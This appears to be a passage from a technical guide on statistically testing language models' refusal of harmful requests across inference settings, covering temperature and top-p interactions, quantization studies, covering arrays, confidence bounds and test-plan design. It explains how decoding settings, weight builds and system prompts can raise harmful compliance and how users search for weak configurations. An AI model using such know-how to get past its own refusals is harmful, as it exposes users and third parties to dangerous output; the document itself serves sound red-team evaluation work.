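Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests under its default settings. A higher temperature alone raises the rate to 4%, and a 4-bit build alone raises it to 6%. With both changes, the measured rate is 10%.

The same four measurements can suggest that the two changes strengthen or weaken each other's effect, depending on whether we compare the combined rate with the sum or the product of their separate effects. Adding the increases of two and four points would give a combined rate of 8%. The measured rate is higher, so the changes seem to strengthen each other's effect. But temperature doubled the rate and the build tripled it, so multiplying would give 12%. The measured rate is lower than that, so the changes seem to weaken each other's effect.

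Let $q_{00}$ be the default rate, $q_{10}$ and $q_{01}$ the rates after each change alone, and $q_{11}$ the rate after both. The two measures of interaction are

$$I_{\text{add}} = q_{11} - q_{10} - q_{01} + q_{00}, \qquad I_{\text{mult}} = \frac{q_{11}\,q_{00}}{q_{10}\,q_{01}}$$

Here $I_{\text{add}}$ is +2 points (0 would mean no interaction) and $I_{\text{mult}}$ is 0.83 (1 would mean no interaction). Statisticians often use a third scale, the log-odds $\ln(q/(1-q))$, which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. On that scale, the predicted rate with no interaction is 11.5%.

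The right scale depends on the purpose. Adding the effects suits a team that wants to know how many extra harmful answers a deployment will produce. Multiplying them makes more sense for comparing models with very different baselines, since a rise of two points doubles a 2% rate but increases a 40% rate by only a twentieth. Reporting all four rates lets readers do either.

Some interactions appear on every scale that preserves the order of the failure rates. For example, if a setting lowers the failure rate at one temperature and raises it at another, its effects at those temperatures have opposite signs on every such scale.

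Interactions also take many responses to detect. With 1,000 independent responses under each of the four configurations, the standard error of $I_{\text{add}}$ is 1.4 points, so the +2 could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 4,000 responses per configuration. For a fixed total number of responses, the standard error is twice as large for an interaction between two settings as for the average effect of one, and it doubles again for three. Detecting a three-way interaction therefore takes about 16 times as many responses as detecting a single setting's effect of the same size.

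### Temperature and top-p

For sampling settings, the formulas alone are enough to produce an interaction. Suppose that at temperature 1, the model's answer to a harmful request starts with a refusal token with probability 0.91, a compliance token with probability 0.07, and some other token with probability 0.02. At another temperature $T$, the probabilities become

$$p_v(T) = \frac{p_v^{1/T}}{\sum_w p_w^{1/T}}$$

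At temperature 1.5, this gives 0.794, 0.144 and 0.062. The table shows the chance that the answer starts with the compliance token.

| Temperature | Top-p off | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 14.4% | 15.3% |

As with "Sorry" and "Sure" in the first example, top-p removes the compliance token at the lower temperature. At 1.5, it removes only the third token, which raises the chance of compliance from 14.4% to 0.144 / 0.938 = 15.3%. Because top-p lowers the chance of compliance at one temperature and raises it at the other, the two settings interact on every scale.

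The change is abrupt. At temperature 1.04, the refusal token has just over 90% of the probability, and top-p leaves no chance of compliance. At 1.05, the refusal token has just under 90%, and the chance of compliance jumps to 8%. A team that tested only 1.0 and 1.5 would see the difference but wouldn't know the temperature at which it begins.

In software that applies top-p before temperature, top-p leaves only the refusal token, so the chance of compliance is 0% at both temperatures. The two settings still interact on the additive scale, because top-p lowers the risk by 7.0 percentage points at one temperature and 14.4 at the other, but not on the multiplicative scale, because top-p multiplies the risk by zero both times.

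A third setting can change the whole pattern. Suppose a different system prompt shifts the original probabilities slightly, to 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02.

| System prompt | Temp. 1.0, top-p off | Temp. 1.0, top-p 0.9 | Temp. 1.5, top-p off | Temp. 1.5, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 0% | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| Different | 9.0% | 9.2% | 16.7% | 17.8% |

Under this prompt, top-p raises the chance of compliance at both temperatures. Its effect therefore depends on temperature and system prompt together, a three-way interaction. A new weight build could also change the effect of top-p, since it too changes the scores.

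Averages over many requests will usually hide these jumps, because each request reaches the threshold at a different temperature.

### Quantization and temperature

The most direct test of two inference settings together is Prasad and Pal (2026), *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models at three precisions (the original 16 bits, 8 bits by GPTQ and 4 bits by AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They ran 161 of the 162 possible combinations and collected 2,000 responses for each, about 322,000 in total. A panel of six models judged the responses.

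Quantizing to 4 bits left attack success unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clearest damage was to SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at the start, whose attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. To measure whether the two settings worsened each other's effects, Prasad and Pal calculated a "Compound Degradation Index", which ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. They describe these values as largely sub-additive, meaning the two changes together usually did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. If the index is $I_{\text{add}}$, the combined effect was between 19.5 points below that sum and 4.5 points above it.

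Whether this rules out compounding on the multiplicative scale depends on the direction of the separate effects. The multiplicative prediction exceeds the additive one by

$$\frac{(q_{10}-q_{00})(q_{01}-q_{00})}{q_{00}}$$

When both changes raise the failure rate, the multiplicative prediction is higher than the additive one, so a result below the additive prediction is also below the multiplicative one. When one change raises the rate and the other lowers it, the multiplicative prediction is lower. Suppose the default rate is 10%, the 4-bit build alone lowers it to 5%, and a higher temperature alone raises it to 20%. The additive prediction is then 15% and the multiplicative prediction is 10%, so a measured rate of 12% would be sub-additive but still above the multiplicative prediction. Prasad and Pal's data could contain such cases, since 4-bit quantization lowered attack success for some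 of their models.

The small positive values may be partly chance. With 2,000 independent responses per configuration and failure rates between 10% and 30%, the standard error of $I_{\text{add}}$ is about 1.3 to 2 percentage points. Nine models, two reduced precisions and five temperatures above 0 allow 90 comparisons, and the largest would typically reach three to five points even if the settings did not interact. The value of −0.195, or −19.5 points, is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

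The study is good evidence that these two settings do not usually amplify each other's effect on average attack success, but it is weaker evidence about individual requests. At temperature 1.0, the rate at which decisions changed reached 53.0%, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Larsen also found more unstable labels at high temperature but no increase in full compliance. Quantization could change which requests become unstable without changing the average. The finding that quantization is usually harmless may also depend on the choice of models, since Kadadekar found that refusal rates fell by more than 50 points in some 4-bit builds.

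Quantization could plausibly cause a larger interaction by acting like a change in temperature. *TempQuant* (2026) compares a quantized model with its 16-bit original by finding the temperature at which the original's next-token predictions are as uncertain as the quantized model's. If a quantized build behaves like the original at 1.5 times the requested temperature, a user who requests 1.0 effectively gets 1.5. In the example above, with top-p 0.9, the original would have no chance of starting with compliance, while such a quantized build would have a 15.3% chance.

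However, *TempQuant* used mathematics and science questions, and its detailed results are for 3-bit builds, so the size of this effect on refusal is unknown. A change in effective temperature also cannot explain the shifts Kaya found under greedy decoding, because temperature never changes which token is most probable. The builds in Kaya's tests must have changed the ranking of tokens.

### How much of the variation comes from interactions

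*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied more things at once, although most were choices about the evaluation. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five public benchmarks, combining four prompt templates, three decoding settings, three numbers of worked examples in the prompt, and two ways of scoring the answers. Excluding invalid combinations left 612 results, all from versions of the models in NF4, a 4-bit format.

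An analysis of variance divided the variation in scores between its sources for the four benchmarks where models could write free text. It first estimates the average effect of each factor, then how far the combined effect of each pair of factors departs from the sum of their average effects. The last column shows the remaining variation.

| Benchmark | Model | Template, decoding and examples | Two-way interactions | Everything else |
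|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate) | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% | 23.2% |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% | 14.9% |
| XSTest (needless refusal) | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% | 14.6% |

Interactions were the largest source of variation on every benchmark, accounting for 41% to 54% of it. That is well above the roughly 24% they would account for if the scores were random numbers. The baseline is that high because interaction terms make up 26 of the 107 independent comparisons among each benchmark's 108 scores.

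The last column, which matters for the choice of strength, combines random noise, all interactions among three or four factors, and the interaction between decoding and worked examples, which the analysis left out. Li and colleagues could not separate these sources because they measured each combination only once, averaging five seeds where decoding was random. But the sources together account for at most 23% of the variation, which suggests that individual factors and pairs explain most of the differences between scores.

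That conclusion does not easily apply to a red team's configurations. Many of the interactions may be between a model and a template, which a team testing only one model would see as ordinary template effects. The analysis cannot show how temperature and top-p affect each other because it combines them in one decoding factor, which compares greedy decoding with temperatures 0.3 and 0.7 at a top-p of 0.9. None of the benchmarks measures compliance with harmful requests.

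Some of the apparent interactions may also come from faults in the evaluation software. The program that extracted answers from the text could read only 48% of them in the worst ToxiGen case with the template that asked the model to reason step by step. More seriously, an earlier version of the study cut off the end of long prompts, which removed the question from some prompts with several worked examples. After Li and colleagues fixed this and seven other faults, individual scores changed by up to 51 points, with most of the largest changes in prompts that combined five examples with step-by-step reasoning.

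The interactions were large enough to change which model scored higher. On TruthfulQA, for one pair of models, the model that scored lower in most of the 48 configurations scored higher in the other 23 (47.9%). Part of this came from mixing two kinds of scoring, and the highest figure for any pair fell to 36.1% when the model always wrote free text. On XSTest, the 48 configurations produced all six possible rankings of the three models, or five when Li and colleagues left out temperature 0.7. A reversed ranking is an interaction between model and configuration that rescaling the scores cannot remove, although small differences in score can also reverse by chance.

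A smaller check compared NF4 with 16-bit weights in 54 matched cases, always with greedy decoding. The typical score difference was 1.7 points, and the ranking of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. But with one pairing of template and scoring method, Yi-1.5-9B scored 20.7 points lower on XSTest with 16-bit weights than with NF4. The difference was below five points with the other three pairings. This looks like a three-way interaction between precision, template and scoring, but it is also the largest of 54 differences, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

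### Studies that change several sampling settings

Large studies often vary several inference settings without showing how they interact. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in ten languages. They ran models from five companies with four combinations of temperature and top-p.

| Name of combination | Temperature | Top-p |
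|---|---|---|
| Low-Creativity | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| High-Risk | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Chaos | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Each temperature was tested with only one value of top-p, so the data cannot separate the effects of the two settings or show whether they interact. Zhang and colleagues report that the higher-temperature combinations consistently had higher attack success within each model family, but the extremes they list are less consistent. The least safe GPT, Gemini and Grok results came from the Chaos combination, while both the safest and the least safe Claude results came from High-Risk, with different models. For DeepSeek, attack success stayed between 2.9% and 3.0%.

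*Q-resafe* (2025) comes closer to crossing three settings: temperature, top-p and top-k. It collected 49 responses to each harmful request using different values of these settings, including responses from quantized models. This can find configurations that produce a harmful answer. In one example, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 seems to avoid a refusal, but there is only one response at each temperature, so the difference could be chance.

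Random changes to the prompt can also interact with random sampling. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that a higher temperature raised attack success, and that adding random changes to the prompt usually brought it back down. The combined effect depended on the model and the kind of change. For Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3, deleting random characters raised attack success further.

No published study appears to vary three or more inference settings in combination and report how they interact to affect harmful compliance. Some safety estimates instead rely on assumptions about these interactions. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, a self-published synthesis on how faster inference reduces safety, adds the effects of quantization and simultaneous requests as if they were independent. It acknowledges that no factorial experiment had tested this assumption.

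### A serving bug that needed several conditions

The software that runs models can also have bugs that appear only when certain settings are combined. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of some Claude models' answers, which began in August 2025, to three separate bugs, one of which affected top-k.

Anthropic's servers used an approximate top-k operation to find the most probable tokens faster. On Google's TPU chips, part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and part used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround because the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the top-k operation, which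 sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The failure therefore occurred only when at least four conditions were met: the TPU version of the software, the approximate method, an affected batch size and an affected model configuration. Even then it was hard to reproduce, because it could change depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported.

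A bug of this kind could make models comply with harmful requests, though Anthropic does not report that this one did. In the earlier example, the refusal token had a probability of 0.91. If the software drops it, only the tokens with probabilities of 0.07 and 0.02 remain, and the chance that the answer starts with compliance rises from 7% to 78%.

A team can look for this fault without judging any responses, by comparing approximate top-k with an exact calculation across chips, batch sizes and number formats and checking that the most probable token is always kept. This is a conventional test with a clear pass or fail, and covering arrays suit such tests well. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) criticized the apparent lack of such unit tests. Anthropic switched to exact top-k and moved more of the calculation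 to 32-bit numbers. Batch size therefore still belongs in tests of the serving software, even though Kadadekar's finding that it rarely changes refusal is a reason to leave it out of the safety array.

### How small the strength can be

The interaction rule is a reasonable starting assumption for serving software, though nobody seems to have checked it there. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) collected 929 bugs and sorted them by six kinds of symptom and 28 root causes. Researchers may be able to check the rule by counting the conditions behind each of these bugs, as NIST did for browsers and medical devices. The top-k bug suggests that they would have to include conditions that no user could see or set.

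No comparable record exists for refusal. Prasad and Pal studied only one pair of settings, so their results cannot show whether a third setting would change the pattern. The small remainder in Li and colleagues' analysis is more relevant, but when a failure requires three settings together, variance shares can make it look like an effect of single settings or pairs.

Suppose a model fails only when one particular temperature, system prompt and build occur together, and each of these settings has four equally common levels. In a full factorial test, which includes every combination equally often, an analysis of variance would attribute one seventh of the variation to single settings, three sevenths to pairs and three sevenths to the triple. Single settings and pairs explain some of the variation because configurations with one or two of these levels fail more often on average, even though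 no configuration fails without all three. A pairwise array could therefore miss a failure even when single settings and pairs together explain most of the variation.

The evidence supports strength 2 as a first screen for refusal, because pairs of settings clearly matter and a pairwise array needs few rows. It does not support a maximum number of interacting settings, like the six conditions found in conventional software. There is reason to test temperature and top-p together with a third setting, because the sampling formulas allow a system prompt or build to reverse their combined effect. In the running example, covering every valid triple of temperature, top-p and system prompt takes at least 40 rows, compared with 16 for pairs.

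## What a coverage claim guarantees

Suppose a team runs the 17-row array and finds no harmful responses. The team can report that it tested every pair of levels. With some assumptions about the model, it can also report that it would have caught certain failures. The result doesn't show that few configurations fail, or that none do.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

The most modest statement is a record of the tests:

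The 17 configurations covered every valid pair of levels at least once, and the team sent the same 100 prompts ten times under each configuration.

NIST calls combinatorial coverage "a static property of the test set". Anyone can check a coverage claim from the list of configurations, without reading the model's responses. The check requires accurate logs and a correct list of constraints, but no assumptions about the model.

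A coverage claim can be true and still leave a gap in testing. In the 17-row array, top-p "off" and top-k "off" occur together only in rows 1, 6, 11 and 16, which all use temperature 0 (greedy decoding). The team therefore never samples from the model's full list of tokens. Another 14 pairs of non-temperature levels also occur only in those four rows, including the role prompt with the first 4-bit build. Repeating the four rows at temperature 1.0 closes the gap and brings the list to 21 configurations. With one response per prompt in the greedy rows, the total is about 17,400 responses instead of 17,000.

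With those 21 configurations, the team can make a statement about detection:

> If one or two listed levels cause a failure rate of at least 26% on one of the 100 prompts, in every configuration above temperature 0 that contains them, the tests had at least a 95% chance of producing that failure.

The 26% is the limit given earlier for ten responses. The statement assumes that the levels have this effect regardless of the other settings, that responses to a given prompt are drawn independently, and that the judge recognizes the failure. If the judge recognizes only 80% of harmful responses, the limit rises from 26% to 32%.

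The same tests are much more sensitive to the average failure rate over the 100 prompts. If the rates on individual prompts are $q_i$ and their average is $\bar q$, the probability that all 1,000 responses in a row are harmless is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{100} (1-q_i)^{10} \;\le\; (1-\bar q)^{1000}$$

because, for a given average, the product is largest when all the rates are equal. A pair that causes an average failure rate of 0.3% therefore has a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful response. These probabilities apply to one failure at a time. If five separate failures each have a 95% chance of detection, the chance of finding all five is 77%.

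A statement about the share of configurations that fail requires a random sample:

> If someone repeats the same test on one of the 1,344 configurations, chosen at random, the probability of seeing a harmful response is below 5%, at 95% confidence.

If 59 combinations of settings are drawn uniformly at random and none produces a harmful response, the $3/N$ rule gives 95% confidence that the probability of a harmful response on another such draw is at most about 5%. This bound holds regardless of how many settings must take particular values together to cause a failure. The rows of a covering array don't support the same bound because they aren't independent random draws.

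The strongest statement is the one readers are most likely to take away:

> No configuration in the space fails.

For ordinary software, a covering array can come close to supporting such a guarantee. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues write in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (2016) that arrays of strength three to six "can provide strong testing". Their claim relies on the interaction rule, which nobody has established for refusal.

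### Why "no configuration fails" is out of reach

Taken literally, the statement is false for at least 144 of the 1,344 configurations. With top-p and top-k off and a temperature above 0, the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so every harmful response has a nonzero probability too. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this to calculate a guaranteed minimum failure rate for a prompt, by searching for harmful responses and adding up the probabilities the model gives them. A search that finds no harmful responses doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero.

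The team therefore has to state a threshold, such as an average failure rate of 1% on its 100 prompts. It could then test every configuration, which would take about 1.3 million responses. If it tests only 21, it can't rule out a 100% failure rate in any of the other 1,323 without assuming something about how behavior varies between configurations.

Wan and Wang's complete grid of distorted images and questions shows the risk of assuming, without testing, that a model that passes some combinations of distortions will pass the rest. Among questions that a model answered correctly under all 40 single distortions and all 25 combinations of the strongest ones, one Qwen model still failed 14.1% under some other combination, and the other failed 11.4%. When questions were selected using 100 combinations instead of 25, the figures were 8.1% and 7.1%.

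Temperature is the best candidate for such an assumption, because its levels have an order. When top-p and top-k are off, the failure rate also changes continuously with temperature. Applying the earlier derivative to every token in a response gives a limit on the slope:

$$\left|\frac{dq}{dT}\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{T^2}\sqrt{q(1-q)\sum_i \mathrm{E}\big[\sigma_i^2\big]}$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the token scores at position $i$, weighted by their current probabilities. This limit is very loose for long responses. If all 100 tokens of a response had the same candidates and scores as in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, a failure rate of 1% at temperature 1.0 could reach 14% at 1.1. Real responses contain many nearly certain tokens, which add little to the sum and so tighten the limit, but the team would need the scores to calculate by how much.

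Top-p sampling removes even this limit. In the earlier example, the chance that the response would start by complying jumped from 0% to 8% between temperatures 1.04 and 1.05.

Measurements also give little reason to assume that a result holds between or beyond the tested levels. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with a top-p of 0.9. On AILuminate, a public set of hazardous requests, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 5.2% and 6.0% from temperature 0 to 1.0, then rose to 14.1% at 1.3. Some of that rise may come from the judge used to score the answers. On a second set of requests, the share rose from 3.4% to 8.3% between temperatures 1.0 and 1.3 when scored by the same judge, but fell from 15.6% to 5.7% when scored by the judge supplied with that set.

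In other models, attack success changes at different settings. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attack success on one benchmark rose sharply at settings above 0.8. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports that attacks on Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 succeeded most often at 0.5 and less often at 1.0, so a team that tested only 0 and 1.0 would have missed the peak.

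Physicists disagree about whether abrupt changes with temperature are a general feature of language models. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model's output for one prompt changed fastest near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5, though it describes the second change as more of a crossover than a true phase transition. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) found no critical temperature in artificial languages whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. Neither paper measured refusal.

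Weight builds and system prompts have no comparable order. Kaya found a near-proportional change when scaling one build's rounding error, but that could help predict only scaled versions of that build, which people don't run. System prompts lack even such a scale, and nobody has shown that similar prompts must give similar failure rates.

### The price of covering many configurations

With one configuration and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. If the team calculates this limit separately for each of 20 configurations, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 64%. A joint statement divides the 5% among the $C$ configurations:

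$$q \;\le\; 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{C}\right)^{1/n} \approx \frac{3 + \ln C}{n}$$

| Configurations in the statement | Limit for each | Responses per configuration for a 1% limit | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/n | 299 | 299 |
| 20 | 6.0/n | 597 | 11,940 |
| 1,296 (all above temperature 0) | 10.2/n | 1,012 | 1,311,552 |

The limit for each configuration rises slowly with $C$ because $C$ is inside a logarithm. Most of the compute goes to running every configuration. The limits apply to a single prompt, or to the average over a fixed list of prompts if each prompt gets the same number of responses.

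In the 21-row plan, 17 rows have a temperature above 0. If their 17,000 responses contain no failures, the team can state with 95% confidence that the average failure rate on the 100 prompts is below 0.6% in all 17 rows. Each prompt has ten responses per row, so the team can state with the same confidence only that all 1,700 individual failure rates, one for each prompt in each row, are below 65%.

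*C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying the output of language models with guardrails, has separate guarantees for a single configuration and for a selected set. One theorem gives an upper limit on the single configuration's risk. Another uses hypothesis tests to select the set and controls the chance that any configuration in it exceeds the allowed risk.

If the model sometimes fails in every configuration, the team will want to know where it fails more often. For two groups of independent responses with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each group is about

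$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 280 responses in each group.

Smaller differences take far more prompts to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts in each group, more than twice the number in the largest of eight evaluation suites in the study. Yet 299 harmless responses are enough to show that a single rate is below 1%. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to show that a model rarely fails but too small to show that one configuration is safer than another.

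Making multiple comparisons further increases the number of responses needed. If the team compares 16 configurations with a default and divides the 5% significance level equally among them, detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 520 responses per configuration. Holm's method, which the software library *evalci* (2026) applies automatically, is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that does not pass. The correction has to include every comparison the team made, not just those it wants to report.

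### Which responses and rows can be pooled

The 1,000 responses in one row are not independent observations of how the model treats harmful requests in general. All ten responses to a prompt share its subject, its wording and anything that makes it hard to refuse, so if the first response is harmful, the second is more likely to be harmful than a response to a randomly chosen prompt.

Kaur uses a standard correction, the design effect. If each prompt gets $m$ responses, then $n$ responses carry about as much information as

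$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q_i)}{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}$$

independent ones. For the earlier hypothetical model that fails 30% of the time on one prompt in ten, $\rho$ is 0.28. Its 1,000 responses are worth about 285, barely enough to detect a rise from 1% to 5%. If a model always fails on some prompts and never on others, $\rho$ is 1 and the 1,000 responses are worth 100. Sending the same prompts to both groups wins back some of this loss.

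The team can also calculate the standard error directly from its results. The clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* amounts to

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{ic} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

where $s_{ic}$ is 1 if response $i$ to prompt $c$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $\bar s$ is the average. Adding up the deviations for each prompt before squaring them preserves the effect of their shared difficulty. The formula fails when there are no harmful responses, because it then gives a standard error of zero. In that case, the team can fall back on the earlier upper limit that counts prompts instead of responses.

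Related prompts can form clusters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit, which reduces one set of 670 judged results to 52 units. To test different system prompts, *RefusalBench* (2026) ran 36 prompts five times each, giving 180 responses per model and system prompt. But these prompts came from only 12 bundles, each with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version.

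The team can pool rows that share a level to estimate their average failure rate. For example, four of the plan's rows above temperature 0 use the system prompt with safety rules. If their 4,000 responses contain no failures, the average failure rate across those rows, on these 100 prompts, is below 0.075%, though one of the four could still have a rate of 0.3%. The average also doesn't extend to the other 320 configurations above temperature 0 with that system prompt, because the team did not choose the four at random.

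Pooling also works for detection if the failure occurs whatever the other settings are. Rows 2 and 17 both test the 8-bit build without a system prompt, so each prompt gets 20 responses under that pair of settings, and the lowest failure rate the team can detect with 95% probability falls from 26% to 14%. If many failures appear in one row and none in the other, some other setting probably matters, and the team should report the rows separately.

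Unknown dependence between tests can limit what any number of passes can show. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that all the test inputs may have been easy, or that the check on the results may have missed real failures. If an assessor cannot rule this out, more passes may stop adding confidence. A few failures can help, probably because they show that the tests can produce a failure and detect it. A red team can get similar reassurance by running its tests on a model it knows is unsafe.

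### A system prompt that nobody listed

Suppose that a fifth system prompt, which the team never considered, makes the model comply with every request. The record of the tests, the statement about detection and the statement about the share of failing configurations would all remain true, because they concern only the original 1,344 configurations. But adding the fifth prompt would create 336 more configurations, all of which fail, and they would make up 20% of the larger space. Even a proof that none of the original configurations fails would not have ruled out these failures.

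The 21 rows can miss a failure that needs three listed levels. Suppose the model complies only when the generic prompt, the second 4-bit build and temperature 1.0 are combined. None of the rows contains all three, and the statement about detection covers only failures that need one or two levels. The failure affects 27 configurations, or 2% of the space, so 59 random draws have a 30% chance of missing it. The claim that at most 5% of configurations fail would still be correct. Only the claim that no configuration fails would be false.

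Unlisted temperatures leave the same gap as unlisted system prompts. The highest temperature in the running example is 1.0, so a team testing OLMo 3 at the example's temperatures would have missed the change at 1.3.

Even a complete list of settings doesn't make up for untested prompts. Kaur shows that a clean result on prompts from one source puts no upper limit on failures with prompts from another, unless something links the two sources. Kaur also compared two standard benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to each other was about 0.18, while their similarity to the real queries was below 0.06. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

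Serving software can change after the test, as it did when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround for top-k. Results can shift even without a deliberate change. Latif and colleagues ran the same OLMo 3 model twice with greedy decoding, and only 55% to 63% of the responses were identical. On one set of requests, 3.0% of answers were unsafe in one run and 3.9% in the other. On the second set, the shares were 4.8% and 5.4%. A coverage claim should therefore include the software version and date, and the team should repeat at least part of the test after an update.

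The hardest case is a user who looks for the weakest setting. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work showing that changing the decoding settings alone can substantially raise the rate of harmful responses. If 5% of configurations fail, a user who tries 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding one that fails. The team used the same calculation to put an upper bound of 5% on the share that fail. A user who learns from each attempt may need far fewer. With open weights, the user can also write a new system prompt, make a new build or train the model to stop refusing.

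To make a claim about such users, a team has to test the search itself. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones. Suppose that a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. The team can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on models with known weaknesses. The rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because it requires models that the team already has good reason to consider acceptable.

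## Drawing up a test plan

A team can test only the settings it can change, so the plan depends on who controls them. Customers of GPT-6.1 Sol can change only the system prompt and the reasoning effort. With a budget of 100,000 responses, a team can test all 20 configurations on 500 prompts, sending each prompt ten times per configuration.

If callers can instead change the system prompt, temperature, top-p and top-k, there are 112 configurations. Running 500 prompts once in each configuration takes 56,000 responses, which leaves 44,000 for repeating the tests with the worst results. Some services accept these settings but ignore them, so the team should first send one open-ended prompt 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at 1.0. If the replies vary as much at 0 as at 1.0, the service is probably ignoring the temperature setting.

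For a model with downloadable weights, testing all 1,344 configurations on 500 prompts, with one response per prompt in each configuration, would require 672,000 responses. The team therefore has to choose which configurations to test based on what it wants to know.

### Deployed, worst or evenly spread

Testing only the deployed configuration shows how often a product fails for the people who use it. Kadadekar recommends this approach, including matching the product's batch size and low-level software. Users could encounter any failure that the tests find. But a developer who releases weights has no single deployment to copy, and a result for one configuration is weak evidence about the next one a company ships.

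Searching for the worst configuration shows what a determined user could get out of the model. This matters most for hosted services that let callers change the settings. A user with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing, so the result from the worst configuration is only a minimum estimate of what that user could achieve.

Spreading tests evenly across configurations shows which settings, and which combinations of a few settings, change the failure rate. A developer needs this information when it doesn't know how people will run the model or hasn't decided which settings to recommend. However, many of the responses come from configurations that few people use.

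European guidance covers the first two purposes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, developers of the most advanced models commit to testing that matches both the expected use of the model and the skill of likely misusers at drawing out its abilities. A test plan for an open-weight model can serve all three purposes if it divides the budget among them.

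### Choosing the rows

The first row is the shipped default, which in the running example is temperature 0.7, top-p and top-k off, no repetition penalty, the generic system prompt and the 16-bit build. A real model's defaults may not be on the team's list of levels. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for Nemotron, neither of which is in the running example. A team testing that model should add these values or replace the nearest levels with them.

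A pairwise array around the default has 16 or 17 rows. The team then raises the strength to three for system prompt, weight build and temperature, which takes at least 64 rows. It chooses these three because system prompts and builds have produced some of the largest measured changes in refusal, and temperature can change which tokens top-p removes.

In this case, 64 rows are also enough. To build them, number the levels as follows:

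| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature ($t$) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| System prompt ($s$) | none | generic | role | safety rules |
| Build ($b$) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit A | 4-bit B |
| Top-p | off | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| Top-k | off | 20 | 50 | |
| Penalty | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | |

Write one row for each combination of $t$, $s$ and $b$, and fill in the other three settings with

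$$\text{top-p} = (s+b+t) \bmod 3, \quad \text{top-k} = (s+2b+t) \bmod 3, \quad \text{penalty} = (s+b+2t+1) \bmod 3$$

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. At temperature 0, top-p and top-k are off instead. The row with $t=2$, $s=1$ and $b=0$ is the default.

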